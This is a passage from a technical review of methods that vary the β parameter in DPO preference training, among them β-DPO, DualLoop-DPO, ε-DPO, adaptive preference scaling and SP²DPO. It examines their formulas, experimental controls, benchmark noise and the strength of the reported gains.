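Wu and colleagues write that all their settings match those of *SimPO*, but their appendix lists defaults of β = 0.1 and a batch size of 64, while the *SimPO* setup used 0.01 and 128. They do not say which values produced the 20.98. They also list the chat dataset UltraChat as their data, whereas the *SimPO* setup for this model used responses to UltraFeedback prompts.

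A badly chosen β for DPO is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because SimPO also scored lower on Mistral. The Llama 3 results agree, so the cause is probably specific to the Mistral runs. One possible cause is the decoding temperature, which Meng and colleagues set to 0.5 for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama 3. If a shared cause took 3.6 points off both Mistral scores, DPO lost another 2.2 points that SimPO did not. That is nearly as much as the 2.6 points Wu and colleagues gained on this model by varying β.

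The apparent size of a gain depends on the baseline. The varying β in *β-DPO* scored 23.56%, which is higher than that paper's own baseline but 3.2 points below the baseline in *SimPO*. Lee and colleagues' method scored 35.6%, which is 8.8 points above the *SimPO* baseline and 14.6 above the *β-DPO* one. A team should run the baseline in its own code and check that it reproduces a published score before claiming an improvement.

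### Controls for a varying β

A varying β can outperform even a well-tuned fixed β for reasons unrelated to how informative the labels are. Each control in the table rules out one of these reasons.

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Tuned fixed β | The method has a better average β |
| Random β values from the same range | Any variation in β would help |
| The same β values, shuffled among pairs | The mix of high and low values helps, whichever pairs receive them |
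| A schedule that depends only on the training step | Raising or lowering β over time helps |
| Equal tuning effort | The method had more chances to get a lucky score |
| Several seeds | A single run was lucky |
| Noise injected at known rates | The method helps for reasons unrelated to label noise |

The schedule control matters because many methods shift the average β during training. In Lee and colleagues' method, β for a pair moves up or down by about 1%, and the batch average becomes the starting point for the next step. If the share of pairs moving down exceeds the share moving up by 10 percentage points in every batch, the average β falls by 0.1% per step, or by 37% over the 469 steps of an epoch with 60,000 pairs. A new run that gives every pair the average β recorded at the same step of the original run tests whether this drift explains a gain.

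The strictest test of whether the right pairs get the right β is to train with the same β values shuffled among the pairs. If the values change during training, a team should shuffle them within each batch, which preserves their distribution and how it changes over time. If all pairs in a batch share one β, the team should shuffle the values among nearby batches instead. Randomly drawn values are a weaker control because their average may differ from the original, but a team can try them before obtaining any measure of informativeness.

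A method can appear better only because more of its settings were tried. Suppose that all settings of two methods are equally good and that each score has an independent random error of 1.7 points. On average, the best of 3 scores will be about 1.4 points too high, and the best of 12 about 2.8 points too high. The real effect is smaller because runs tested on the same prompts share some of their error. Lee and colleagues searched 12 combinations of settings, as many as Meng and colleagues had searched for DPO, but Lee and colleagues also started from the best β found in that earlier search.

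Injecting label noise tests whether a varying β outperforms a fixed one because it responds to noise. Swapping a random 10%, 20% and 30% of the training labels raises the flip rate. Researchers can instead raise the noise scale τ by estimating each reward gap Δ with a reward model and drawing new labels with probability σ(Δ/τ), using the larger τ. The best fixed β may change with the noise, so it has to be tuned again at each noise level. If the varying β responds to noise, its advantage over the fixed β should grow as noise increases, and swapped pairs should receive a different average β from the others.

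### How precisely a benchmark measures a gain

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, and the judge compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo. If outcomes are independent across prompts, a win rate of 42% has a standard error of

√(0.42 × 0.58 / 805) ≈ 1.7 percentage points.

A judge that gives a degree of preference between 0 and 1 can only make this figure smaller. The figure is approximate for length-controlled scores because length control changes the calculation.

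If two models score near 42% and their results are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.7 × √2 ≈ 2.5 points, so a gain must be about 4.8 points to be significant at the 5% level. Wu and colleagues report a smaller gain of 2.9 points on Llama 3. The two Mistral baselines differ by 5.8 points, which is too much to attribute to prompt sampling.

But two models tested on the same prompts do not have independent results, since both tend to win on the easy prompts and lose on the hard ones. Pairing the comparisons removes this shared variation. Let b be the share of prompts on which only the new model beats GPT-4 Turbo, and c the share on which only the old one does. The gain is b − c, and its standard error is

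√((b + c − (b − c)²) / 805).

Suppose the win rate rises from 42% to 45%. If b is 14% and c is 11%, the standard error is 1.8 points and the gain could be due to chance. If b is 6.5% and c is 3.5%, the standard error is 1.1 points and the same gain is significant. The two win rates are the same in both cases, so a paper should also report b and c or release its results for each prompt.

Pairing does not remove the variation between training runs. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, comparing one run of each method adds a standard error of 2.1 points, which combines with the paired standard error of 1.8 to give 2.8. Using five seeds per method reduces the total to about 2.0. Detecting a small gain also requires more prompts. If the two models' results differ on a quarter of the prompts, it takes about 2,500 prompts for a gain of 2 points to equal two standard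 errors, even before counting the variation between seeds.

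## Changing β from batch to batch

A simple way to vary β during training is to compute one value for each batch of pairs, as β-DPO does (Wu et al., NeurIPS 2024). β-DPO raises β when the model separates the responses in a batch by more than usual and lowers β when the model separates them by less. Later papers on varying β use β-DPO as a baseline.

The case for this rule rests on the experiment with Anthropic HH dialogues, in which a higher β hurt on the original pairs and helped on pairs with worse rejected responses. Wu and colleagues plot the model's implicit reward margins for these data, but they named the two versions by which model wrote the responses. They call the original pairs "low gap" because one model wrote both responses, and the new pairs "high gap" because a fine-tuned 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote the rejected ones.

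The replacement therefore changed the source of the responses as well as the gap between them. In the high-gap pairs, a model can fit every label from Pythia's style alone. The models in training were fine-tuned Pythia models, so the rejected responses also resembled their own output. Making such text less probable shifts probability to other text, which need not be better, and a low β lets this continue for longer. The benefit of a higher β on these pairs may come from limiting that shift. A cleaner experiment would sample eight responses to each prompt from one model and score them with a trusted reward model. Pairing the best response with either the second best or the worst would then vary the gap while keeping the source fixed.

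### The batch formula and the filter

For each pair, β-DPO computes M = β₀h, the implicit reward margin at a base value β₀, usually 0.1. It then sets

β_batch = β₀ · [1 + α(M̄ − M₀)],

where M̄ is the average of M over the batch, M₀ is a running average from earlier batches, and α controls how strongly β responds. After each batch, M₀ moves a tenth of the way towards the new mean:

M₀ ← 0.9M₀ + 0.1M̄.

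The pseudocode updates M₀ before it computes β, so β responds to only 90% of the difference between a batch and the earlier average.

If β₀ = 0.1, α = 0.5 and M₀ = 1 (after its update), a batch mean of 0 gives β = 0.05, a mean of 1 gives 0.10 and a mean of 3 gives 0.20. A mean of −1 gives β = 0, so the loss no longer depends on h and the model learns nothing from the batch. Below −1, β is negative, and minimising the loss trains the model to favour the rejected responses.

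Neither the equations nor the pseudocode sets a minimum for β. The README of the reference code in *A Novel Alignment Approach based on Information Fusion View*, as reproduced by the software repository index Ecosyste.ms, includes instructions for setting α and the share of pairs to drop, but doesn't mention a minimum for β.

One experiment suggests that the code somehow keeps β positive. Wu and colleagues replaced the running average with fixed values of M₀ from 0 to 10. With M₀ = 10 and α = 0.6, the formula gives a β that starts at −0.5 and stays negative until the batch mean exceeds 8.3. Training with a negative β should have made the model worse, yet its win rate was nearly 57%, within half a point of the result with the running average. The code may clamp β at a small positive value, or it may scale the margins differently. If it clamps β, this run had an almost constant low β and did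 about as well as the adaptive version. Anyone reusing the method should log β for every batch and add a floor if the code has none.

The method also drops a fifth of each batch. It gives each pair the weight

w = exp(−(M − M₀)² / (2s²)),

where s is a running estimate of the standard deviation of M, and draws 80% of the pairs without replacement, favouring those with larger weights. If margins follow a normal distribution, a pair at the average stays in a large batch about 94% of the time. A pair one standard deviation away stays 81% of the time, a pair two away 31% and a pair three away 3%.

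### Results with and without the filter

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes on the original HH pairs. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with the chosen ones in the dataset. The table gives win rates in per cent for the smallest and largest models.

| Method | 410 million parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with β = 0.1 | 26.19 | 51.51 |
| Batch β only | 27.15 | 55.19 |
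| Filter only | 29.03 | 53.42 |
| Batch β and filter | 30.18 | 57.07 |

The filter helped the small model more, and the batch β helped the large one more. With 1.4 billion parameters, the batch β alone raised the win rate from 42.78% to 43.51%, and adding the filter raised it to 48.67%, a further gain about seven times as large. The paper reports overall improvements of more than 10%, but that figure is relative, and the absolute gains are 4 to 6 percentage points.

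The runs with a fixed M₀ give a rough idea of the noise in these scores. As M₀ rose from 5 to 7 to 10, the win rate fell from about 55.6% to 53.2% and then rose to nearly 57%. Nothing in the formula would explain this pattern, so differences of two or three points may well be chance. The batch β's gain of 3.7 points on the largest model is not much larger than that.

A sweep over α is better evidence of a real effect. Performance rose with α, usually peaked between 0.6 and 1.0, and then declined. However, the plotted curves use exponential smoothing, which makes neighbouring values look more alike than they were. The sweep covered nine values of α and five filter settings, so the method had more chances of a lucky score than DPO with β = 0.1.

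The method raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 2.6 and 2.9 points for DPO, and for SimPO by 2.0 points on Mistral and 1.7 on Llama 3. All four scores improved, but each gain is only about one to two standard errors of a single score, so none is convincing on its own. For DPO on Mistral, the raw win rate fell from 21.60% to 20.42%, so that gain depends on the adjustment for length.

#### What the filter removes

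Wu and colleagues describe close pairs as high-quality, informative data, but find that dropping the pairs with the "smallest discrepancies" helps. They sorted the pairs in each batch by gradient and compared dropping the top 20%, the bottom 20%, and 10% from each end. Dropping the top 20% worked best, and they suggest that these pairs are especially likely to have flipped labels.

The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because margins can be negative. DPO gives the largest gradients to pairs with the most negative M, where the model disagrees with the label. Suppose M averages 1 in a batch, with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest fifth of pairs then have margins below about −0.7, so the dropped pairs are mostly ones that the model ranks opposite to the label, and many pairs with margins near zero remain.

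This suggests that the default filter helps mainly by removing pairs whose labels contradict the model. It also removes pairs with very large positive margins, but those barely contribute to the gradient anyway. The filter was especially helpful on the summarisation dataset, where Wu and colleagues expected more label noise. They say in their slides that the filter is not new and that they use it because it makes training more stable.

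### How much shuffled batches differ

Wu and colleagues also mixed high-gap and low-gap pairs to imitate a dataset of uneven quality. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Share of high-gap pairs | Fixed β | Batch β | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.17 | 57.68 | 7.5 |
| 20% | 50.56 | 56.15 | 5.6 |
| 30% | 47.95 | 51.25 | 3.3 |
| 40% | 29.15 | 34.92 | 5.8 |

A batch β can suit the quality of the data only if quality differs between batches, and random shuffling removes most of that difference. In a batch of 64 pairs from the 40% mixture, the share of high-gap pairs has a standard deviation of

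√(0.4 × 0.6 / 64) ≈ 6 percentage points.

About two-thirds of batches therefore contain between 34% and 46% high-gap pairs. If high-gap pairs have margins 3 units larger on average and α is 0.6, a batch with 46% high-gap pairs gets a β of about 0.11, and one with 34% gets about 0.09. The earlier experiment compared β = 0.1 with β = 0.5, so these adjustments are tiny compared with the differences that motivated the method. Within each batch, high-gap and low-gap pairs still share one β.

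The pattern of gains doesn't fit the informativeness explanation either. Batch composition varies less in the 10% mixture (the standard deviation is under 4 points), yet that mixture shows the largest gain. The batch-β results also appear to include the filter, while the fixed-β results do not, so the table cannot separate the effect of changing β from that of the filter.

The running average nearly rules out another possible explanation, a gradual change in the average β. If the mean margin rises by g per batch, M₀ lags behind it by 9g. At α = 0.6, a steady rise from 0 to 2 over one epoch on HH (about 2,600 batches) would increase β by only 0.4%. If the whole rise happened in the first 200 batches, β would still be only about 5% higher during them.

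The filter is therefore the best-supported source of the improvement, though chance and extra tuning may have contributed. A larger fixed β might also have done well on the mixtures. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, high-gap pairs favoured a higher β, and the batch β recovered less than a third of the 19 points that DPO lost between the 30% and 40% mixtures. Reversing the sign of α would be an easy further test. If α = −0.6 scored as well as α = 0.6, the gain could not come from giving a higher β to batches with larger margins.

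#### Why the per-pair version did worse

Applying the same formula to each pair separately gave win rates of 49.18% in the 10% mixture and 16.82% in the 40% mixture, both lower than with a fixed β. Wu and colleagues found that per-pair values widened the distribution of margins and concluded that setting β this way magnifies outliers.

The formula itself may be the cause, because individual margins vary much more than batch averages. With α = 0.6 and M₀ = 1, a pair with M = −3 gets β = −0.14. Without a floor, training then pushes the model further against that pair's label, which makes both the margin and β more negative. This feedback would widen the distribution, as observed. With a floor, β would be extreme only at high values, such as 0.34 for a pair with M = 5.

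A separate experiment with SimPO on Llama 3 replaced the implicit margins with scores from external reward models. With PairRM, the batch version gained 1.0 points and the per-pair version lost 0.9. With ArmoRM, the batch version gained 1.2 points and the per-pair version lost 4.7. These results, especially the large loss with ArmoRM, count against using this linear formula for each pair, but not necessarily against other per-pair rules, which keep β within a narrow or fixed range.

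### DualLoop-DPO: raising β on uncertain batches

Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, adjusts β in nearly the opposite direction. The method, DualLoop-DPO, has a fast loop that responds to the current batch and a slow loop that follows the KL divergence. The fast loop sets

β = β_base · (1 + 4H),

where H is the entropy of the batch, a measure of how uncertain the model is. Chai gives no formula for H, but the argument concerns pairs with margins near zero. A natural reading is that H is the entropy of the model's predicted preference, scaled to equal 1 when the prediction is 50–50.

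The slow loop updates the base value:

β_base ← β_base · exp(0.01 · (K − 0.04)/0.04),

where K is a moving average of the KL divergence and 0.04 is the target. The base starts at 0.1, stays between 0.05 and 2.0, and doesn't change while K is within 10% of the target. With no divergence at all, it falls by 1% per step and takes about 70 steps to reach its floor.

The next table compares the two methods when every pair in a batch has the same margin. It uses the earlier settings for β-DPO and assumes that β_base is still 0.1.

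| Implicit reward margin | β-DPO | DualLoop-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Both methods are meant to strengthen updates on close pairs, but at a margin of zero, Chai's sets β ten times as high as Wu and colleagues' β-DPO. Wu and colleagues lower β to get what they call "assertive updates", while Chai raises it because the gradient contains a factor of β. In a one-epoch run, each pair contributes to a single update, and lowering β weakens that update whenever the implicit reward margin is below about 1.28. β-DPO therefore weakens updates on close batches instead of strengthening them. That can still help if labels on close pairs are often wrong, but raising β makes more sense if the labels are right and the model hasn't learned them yet.

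In IPO, the DPO variant mentioned in the previous section, a lower β does strengthen early updates, because the loss is (h − 1/(2β))² and its pull at h = 0 is 1/β. Wu and colleagues report that their method gave a 17.9% relative improvement over IPO. Since the same rule weakens early updates on close batches under DPO but strengthens them under IPO, the gains on both are unlikely to come from the size of those updates. The filter would be a simpler explanation, if Wu and colleagues also used it with IPO.

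The slow loop in DualLoop-DPO may also change β in the wrong direction. It raises β when drift from the reference model exceeds the target, but Chai writes that a high β amplifies updates and causes excessive drift. If so, the loop makes the drift worse. Raising β does limit drift in runs long enough for the gradients from most pairs to become small, but these runs lasted only 120 steps.

#### The evidence for DualLoop-DPO

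Chai trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 300 UltraFeedback pairs, in batches of four, with one random seed. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged responses to 200 held-out prompts. Across both judges, DualLoop-DPO won 87.0% of comparisons against the starting model, 86.3% against training with the best fixed β, and 86.0% against training with a β that followed a schedule. These differences are very large for so little training.

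The fixed-β baseline is questionable because the sweep covered only 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and 0.2 did best. If H has the meaning assumed here, it equals 1 when training begins, so DualLoop-DPO starts at β = 0.5 for every batch. The method may have won because its average β was higher. A run with β fixed at 0.5 would have tested this. Removing the fast loop lowered the win rate from 86% to 80%, so most of the advantage did not depend on responding to uncertain batches.

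The win rates are also hard to reconcile. In the sweep, the model trained with the best fixed β beat the starting model in 92% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini and 84% of those judged by Gemini, an average of 88%. DualLoop-DPO beat the same starting model 87% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, in which log-odds add, the two trained models should therefore split their direct comparisons almost evenly, but DualLoop-DPO won 86% of them. The sweep used only 50 prompts, but even if the fixed-β model's true win rate against the starting model was 79%, two standard errors lower, DualLoop-DPO's predicted win rate in the direct comparisons would be only 64%.

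A judge that tends to pick the first response could produce such a pattern if the order was not randomised. That cannot be the whole explanation, because DualLoop-DPO won only 30.5% of comparisons with the starting model when the judges assessed safety on Anthropic HH prompts. Every model trained with DPO did worse than the starting model on this test, although DualLoop-DPO beat the model trained with a fixed β in 83.3% of comparisons.

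In direct comparisons with β-DPO, DualLoop-DPO won 91.3% of the time according to GPT-4o-mini and 63.8% according to Gemini. The judges must therefore have disagreed on at least 27% of the prompts. Chai attributes the disagreement to near-ties. Both judges favoured DualLoop-DPO, but the estimated size of its advantage depends heavily on the judge.

Chai acknowledges that the fast loop assumes uncertainty comes from what the model has yet to learn and not from noisy labels. To check this, Chai had 90 prompts judged three times, and about 7% of verdicts changed regardless of entropy. This shows that the judge is fairly consistent, but the training labels could still be wrong, because a judge with a fixed bias would give the same wrong answer all three times. Swapping a known share of training labels and checking whether those pairs have higher entropy would test the assumption directly.

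### Grouped batches and small micro-batches

Batch-level control makes more sense when each batch comes from one source, such as one annotator, one judge model or one round of data collection. In shuffled batches of 64, any difference between batch averages is due to chance. If each batch instead comes from one annotator, and differences between annotators account for 10% of the variance in margins, the variance of a batch average is 0.1 + 0.9/64 ≈ 0.114 times the variance of a single margin. About 88% of the variance between batches therefore reflects real differences between annotators.

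Margins are still an indirect measure of noise, since one annotator may have labelled easier prompts. If a team can estimate each source's noise scale from repeated labels, it can set β from that estimate. It can then mix sources within a batch and give each pair its source's β, so that no update depends on a single annotator. Grouping batches by source is mainly useful when the training code accepts only one β per step, or when the data arrive one source at a time.

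The running average M₀ in β-DPO works badly when many consecutive batches come from the same source. Suppose α = 0.6 and a new source raises the mean margin by 2. β is then 108% above its base value on the first batch, 42% on the tenth and 15% on the twentieth, although the data have not changed since the switch. Alternating the sources or fixing M₀ in advance keeps M₀ near the overall average.

The "batch" in the formula may also be smaller than the batch size set in the configuration file. When a full batch doesn't fit in memory, training code splits it into micro-batches and adds up their gradients. The example command in the README that Ecosyste.ms reproduces has a batch size of 64, two accumulation steps and four GPUs, so each GPU handles eight pairs at a time. Unless the code combines margins across GPUs and accumulation steps, β depends on the average margin of those eight pairs. Lee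 and colleagues also criticise β-DPO for depending on the micro-batch size.

The table shows the effect for α = 0.6 and normally distributed margins with a standard deviation of 2. It leaves out the filter and assumes that M₀ updates after every average.

| Pairs averaged | Standard deviation of β, relative to β₀ | Chance that β is zero or negative |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 14% | Negligible |
| 32 | 20% | Negligible |
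| 8 | 39% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 55% | 4% |
| 1 | 111% | 18% |

With one pair per micro-batch, the batch method becomes the per-pair version that did badly in the mixture experiment. Two teams with the same settings but different amounts of GPU memory could therefore train with quite different values of β. Chai's comparison used an effective batch size of four, so β-DPO averaged over at most four pairs. Its poor results there are weak evidence of how it performs with batches of 64.

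To avoid the problem, the code can compute the margins for the whole batch before any gradients, average them across all GPUs, and use the resulting β for every micro-batch. This requires an extra forward pass when gradients accumulate over several steps. Using the previous batch's average requires no extra computation, but in shuffled data that average contains no information about the pairs in the current batch.

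## Changing β from pair to pair

A β shared by a whole batch cannot be adjusted for a single doubtful label. The linear formula in β-DPO did badly when Wu and colleagues applied it to individual pairs. Later methods set β for each pair by other rules, most of which keep it within a narrow or bounded range. They base it on information from the model being trained or on ratings of the pair from other language models. MixDPO instead fits one distribution of β to the whole dataset.

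### ε-DPO: small steps based on the model's own margins

ε-DPO, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, estimates whether a slightly different β would separate a pair's two responses more clearly. For a small number ε, 0.01 in the main runs, it considers the values β/(1 + ε) and β/(1 − ε). It then estimates the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one at each value. If the log-odds rise steadily as β falls, the pair gets the lower value. If they rise steadily as β rises, it gets the higher one. Otherwise β stays the same. The decision for one pair doesn't depend on the other pairs in its micro-batch, unlike in β-DPO.

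Training a new model for each β would be far too slow, so the method relies on the closed-form solution. Dividing β by a factor k raises the reweighting exp(r/β) to the power k, which gives

π(β/k) ∝ π(β)^k · π₀^(1−k).

For whole responses, the log-odds at β/k are z₀ + kh, where z₀ is the reference model's log-odds and h is the log-ratio margin. They rise with k whenever h is positive, so applying the rule here would simply lower β when the model has moved towards the chosen response and raise it when the model has moved away.

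Lee and colleagues apply the formula token by token instead. They mix the two models' logits, the raw scores for each possible next token, and normalise at every step. Differentiating the resulting log-odds at k = 1 gives

h − (K_w − K_l),

where K_w and K_l add up the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions over the chosen and rejected responses. For small ε, β falls if h is greater than K_w − K_l and rises if it is smaller. Longer responses accumulate more divergence, so length affects the decision. If the divergence averages 0.05 per token and the chosen response is 100 tokens longer, β rises unless h exceeds 5.

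The four example pairs in the paper fit this pattern. β rises in the two where the chosen response is longer and falls in the two where the rejected response is longer. It rises for a pair about sore gums despite a margin of +30.4, and falls for a pair about measuring belly fat despite a margin of −12.0. Lee and colleagues picked the examples for their extreme margins, so we would need a larger sample to learn how often length determines whether β rises or falls.

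#### Opposite decisions to β-DPO

Lee and colleagues applied their test to models trained with DPO on Anthropic HH. Pairs for which the test raises β had smaller margins on average than those for which it lowers β. β-DPO instead raises β for pairs with large margins. Lee and colleagues argue that their method strengthens the training signal from confusing pairs, because the gradient contains a factor of β.

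The difference in average margins follows largely from the rule, since a large h favours a lower β. This difference doesn't show that the confusing pairs have correct labels. Once a model has learned the general pattern in the data, a pair with a flipped label tends to have a negative margin, and ε-DPO then tends to raise that pair's β.

The examples also show how hard it is to judge a label from a margin. One prompt is about the singer Bessie Smith. The chosen answer only gives links, and the rejected one is a long biography. Lee and colleagues describe the pair as close to a flipped label, and treat their method's lower β here as a point in its favour. But the biography contains details that look invented, including a different birth name, so the labeller may have been right to prefer the links.

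The differences in β between pairs are tiny. With ε = 0.01, the highest β in a batch is 2% above the lowest, so a confusing pair starts with about 2% more influence than a clear one. The gradual drift in the average β, which carries over from batch to batch, may have a larger effect. Lee and colleagues found that a larger ε made KL divergence grow faster, which is consistent with a falling β.

#### Results on Llama 3 and Mistral

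The table compares ε-DPO with DPO on instruction-tuned models. Arena-Hard consists of difficult user prompts, and its scores are win rates in per cent.

| Benchmark | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, ε-DPO | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, ε-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 40.3 | 46.4 | 26.8 | 35.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 37.9 | 44.9 | 24.9 | 29.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 32.6 | 36.7 | 16.3 | 17.2 |
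| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 7.8 |

The length-controlled gains of 6.1 and 8.8 points are too large to attribute to the choice of prompts. Results on other benchmarks are less consistent. On Arena-Hard with Mistral, six of the nine other preference methods in the comparison scored higher than ε-DPO.

On Llama 3, ε-DPO also beat the length-controlled scores of β-DPO (43.4%) and of two versions of TR-DPO (42.8% and 43.5%). TR-DPO had higher raw win rates, at about 47%. Lee and colleagues took these scores from other papers too.

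ε-DPO started at β = 0.01, the lowest value in the DPO sweep. If β then fell during training, the method explored a range that the baseline never reached. DPO at fixed values of 0.005, 0.003 and 0.001 would test this, as would a run that copies only the schedule of average β.

The KL comparison leaves the same question open. In the dialogue experiment where ε-DPO outscored TR-DPO at equal KL divergence, ε-DPO's best score was also higher than DPO's. That experiment used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, with the reward model PairRM as the judge. ε-DPO could have scored higher because it moved further from the reference model, so a fair comparison would need to include DPO runs with β below 0.01.

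ε-DPO requires no extra forward passes, but it does need the reference model's logits for the whole vocabulary. Lee and colleagues suggest that a team could compute them in advance to save memory. DPO would need to store only one number per response. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, as in Llama 3, the logits for a 400-token response take about 100 megabytes at two bytes each. For 60,000 pairs, that comes to 12 terabytes.

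### Adaptive preference scaling: more room for clear pairs

The 1% steps of ε-DPO leave pairs almost equal. Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, instead allow large differences. They give each pair a scaling factor, written s here because τ already denotes the noise scale, and minimise

−s · log σ(h/s) + ρs

over both the model and s. The factor s must stay between a lower and an upper bound, and ρ is a constant between −log 2 and 0. A few steps of Newton's method find the best s each time a pair comes up, so the extra cost is small.

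The coefficient on h inside the logistic function is 1/s, so a large s corresponds to a small β. Hong and colleagues prove that, if the share p of people who prefer one response is known, the best s is its upper bound when the entropy of p is below −ρ and its lower bound when the entropy is above −ρ. With ρ = −0.5, the switch comes at p ≈ 0.8, so pairs on which more than 80% of people agree get the smallest β and all others get the largest.

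In training, the method sees one label and not p. Differentiating the loss with respect to s gives the entropy of the model's own prediction, σ(h/s), plus ρ. The best s between the bounds therefore makes that entropy equal to −ρ. With ρ = −0.5, this happens when |h|/s = log 4, or

s = |h|/1.39.

The scale s depends on the size of the margin h but not its sign, so a pair with a large margin gets the same large s whether the model agrees or disagrees with the label. While s is between its bounds, the pair's pull under this loss, σ(−h/s), is 0.2 if the model agrees with the label and 0.8 if it disagrees. In ordinary DPO the pull of an agreeing pair fades as its margin grows, but here it stays at 0.2 until s reaches its upper bound, so the margins of clear pairs keep growing.

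#### What the experiments measured

Hong and colleagues tested the reward-model version on three simulated robots, with ten random seeds for each. Average returns rose from 2,724 to 2,875 on HalfCheetah, from 2,918 to 3,177 on Ant, and from 1,325 to 1,692 on Hopper. The preference labels came from the tasks' true rewards, so these gains probably reflect a more flexible reward model rather than better handling of human error.

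The adaptive method also made reward models easier to select. Teams often choose the reward model that predicts held-out preferences most accurately, but that model doesn't always produce the best policy. On Hopper, selecting by accuracy instead of by return reduced the standard method's return by 44% and the adaptive method's by 33%. On HalfCheetah, the reductions were 4% and less than 1%.

For language, Hong and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on summarisation and dialogue, with Claude 2 as the judge. They report higher win rates than DPO on both tasks. On dialogue, a variant with a different penalty on s raised the win rate against the starting model from 53.4% to 56.0%, but predicted preferences slightly less accurately. On summarisation, s was larger on average for pairs that labellers had marked with higher confidence, so the learned scales contain some information about preference strength.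 The method adds three settings, and they searched carefully over ρ, which had a substantial effect.

### SP²DPO: ratings from other models

In SP²DPO, the signal comes from outside the model in training. He and colleagues multiply the rated magnitude of a difference by the annotator's confidence, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and set

β = 0.03 + 0.27 × magnitude × confidence.

The default version takes the median product over three prompts for each of three annotator models, converts each median into a β, and averages the three results. The values stay fixed throughout training.

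The annotators' confidence covers both whether the difference is real and whether the label favours the right response. A flipped label should get low confidence even when the difference is large. With a magnitude of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.1, β is 0.054, close to the minimum. ε-DPO and adaptive scaling lack this safeguard because they use the sign or size of the model's margin and treat the label as correct.

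The annotators also name the type of difference, but the formula doesn't use it. A safety difference and a style difference get the same β if their magnitude and confidence are equal. He and colleagues argue that safety pairs should shape the model more strongly, but under this formula they do so only if annotators rate those differences as larger or more certain.

β-DPO raises β for pairs with larger gaps to hold back updates on them, while SP²DPO raises it to strengthen those updates.

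#### Four models against fixed and random β

He and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned models on UltraFeedback. For the baseline, they tried fixed β values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. As a control, they drew β for each pair uniformly at random between 0.03 and 0.3. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in per cent, with dashes for missing results.

| Model | Before training | Random β | Tuned fixed β | SP²DPO, default | SP²DPO, best version |
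|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.81 | 6.02 | 7.45 | 6.82 | 7.55 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.96 | 39.35 | 41.08 | 41.02 | 42.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.68 | – | 32.57 | – | 31.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.65 | 32.02 | 34.80 | 34.19 | 34.19 |

The default version trails the tuned fixed β on all three models where both have results, by 0.63, 0.06 and 0.61 points. The best version beats the tuned fixed β on Qwen and Gemma, by 0.10 and 1.07 points, but trails it on the other two models.

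He and colleagues chose the best version for each model by its score on AlpacaEval 2, the same benchmark on which they report results. They chose the fixed β the same way, but from only three values. Three annotators and three prompts give nine single-annotator versions, not counting the ensembles. By the earlier calculation, which assumes equally good settings, the best of nine would on average score 1.1 points above the best of three. The gain on Gemma is about that size, so the extra attempts could account for much of it, even if runs share some of their error.

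The best version also differs from model to model. GPT-5-mini gave the best annotations for Qwen, Qwen-Max for Gemma and Gemini 2.0 Flash for Mistral, while the ensemble was best for Llama. If one annotator gave clearly better ratings, it would probably have been best for more than one model.

The comparison with random β provides some evidence that the ratings help. The default version beat random β on all three models, by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.2 points, though three wins out of three would happen by chance one time in eight. The two versions may also have differed in average β, since the random values average 0.165 and the rated ones may not. Shuffling the rated values would have been a stricter control because it keeps their average the same. The tuned fixed β beat random β by at least as much on each model, with margins of 1.4, 1.7 and 2.8 points.

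He and colleagues present the schedule mainly as a way to avoid sweeping β for every model. Without a sweep, the default comes within 0.7 points of the tuned baseline, which is useful if this holds for other models. A fair test would compare the schedule with an untuned β of 0.1 for every model, since that requires no annotation. The baseline's sweep also left out values below 0.1, although much lower values have done well in other work on UltraFeedback prompts. The annotations take nine model judgements per pair, so they make sense only for a team that will reuse them across many models.

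### A close pair and a clear pair under opposite rules

SP²DPO gives clear pairs a larger β, and adaptive scaling gives them a smaller one. The choice matters for pairs like the two medical comparisons from earlier, where 60% of labellers prefer the better answer on the close pair and 90% do on the clear pair.

Suppose annotators rate the close pair 0.2 for magnitude and 0.4 for confidence, and the clear pair 0.9 for both. SP²DPO then sets β to 0.03 + 0.27 × 0.08 ≈ 0.052 for the close pair and 0.03 + 0.27 × 0.81 ≈ 0.249 for the clear one. For adaptive scaling, suppose ρ = −0.5 and s is bounded between 0.1 and 10. The close pair has an entropy of 0.67, so s = 0.1 and β = 1/s = 10. The clear pair has an entropy of 0.33, so s = 10 and β = 0.1.

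With unlimited labels, each pair ends at a margin of log(p/(1 − p)) divided by its β.

| Rule | β, close pair | β, clear pair | Final h, close pair | Final h, clear pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed β | 0.10 | 0.10 | 4.1 | 22 |
| SP²DPO | 0.052 | 0.249 | 7.9 | 8.8 |
| Adaptive scaling | 10 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 22 |

SP²DPO gives the minor difference in length nearly the same final margin as the missing medical caveat, although it is meant to give the caveat more weight. Adaptive scaling widens the difference between the pairs, so the model learns almost nothing from the close pair. If both pairs have τ = 1 and the intended penalty is 0.1, the fixed β is already right for both.

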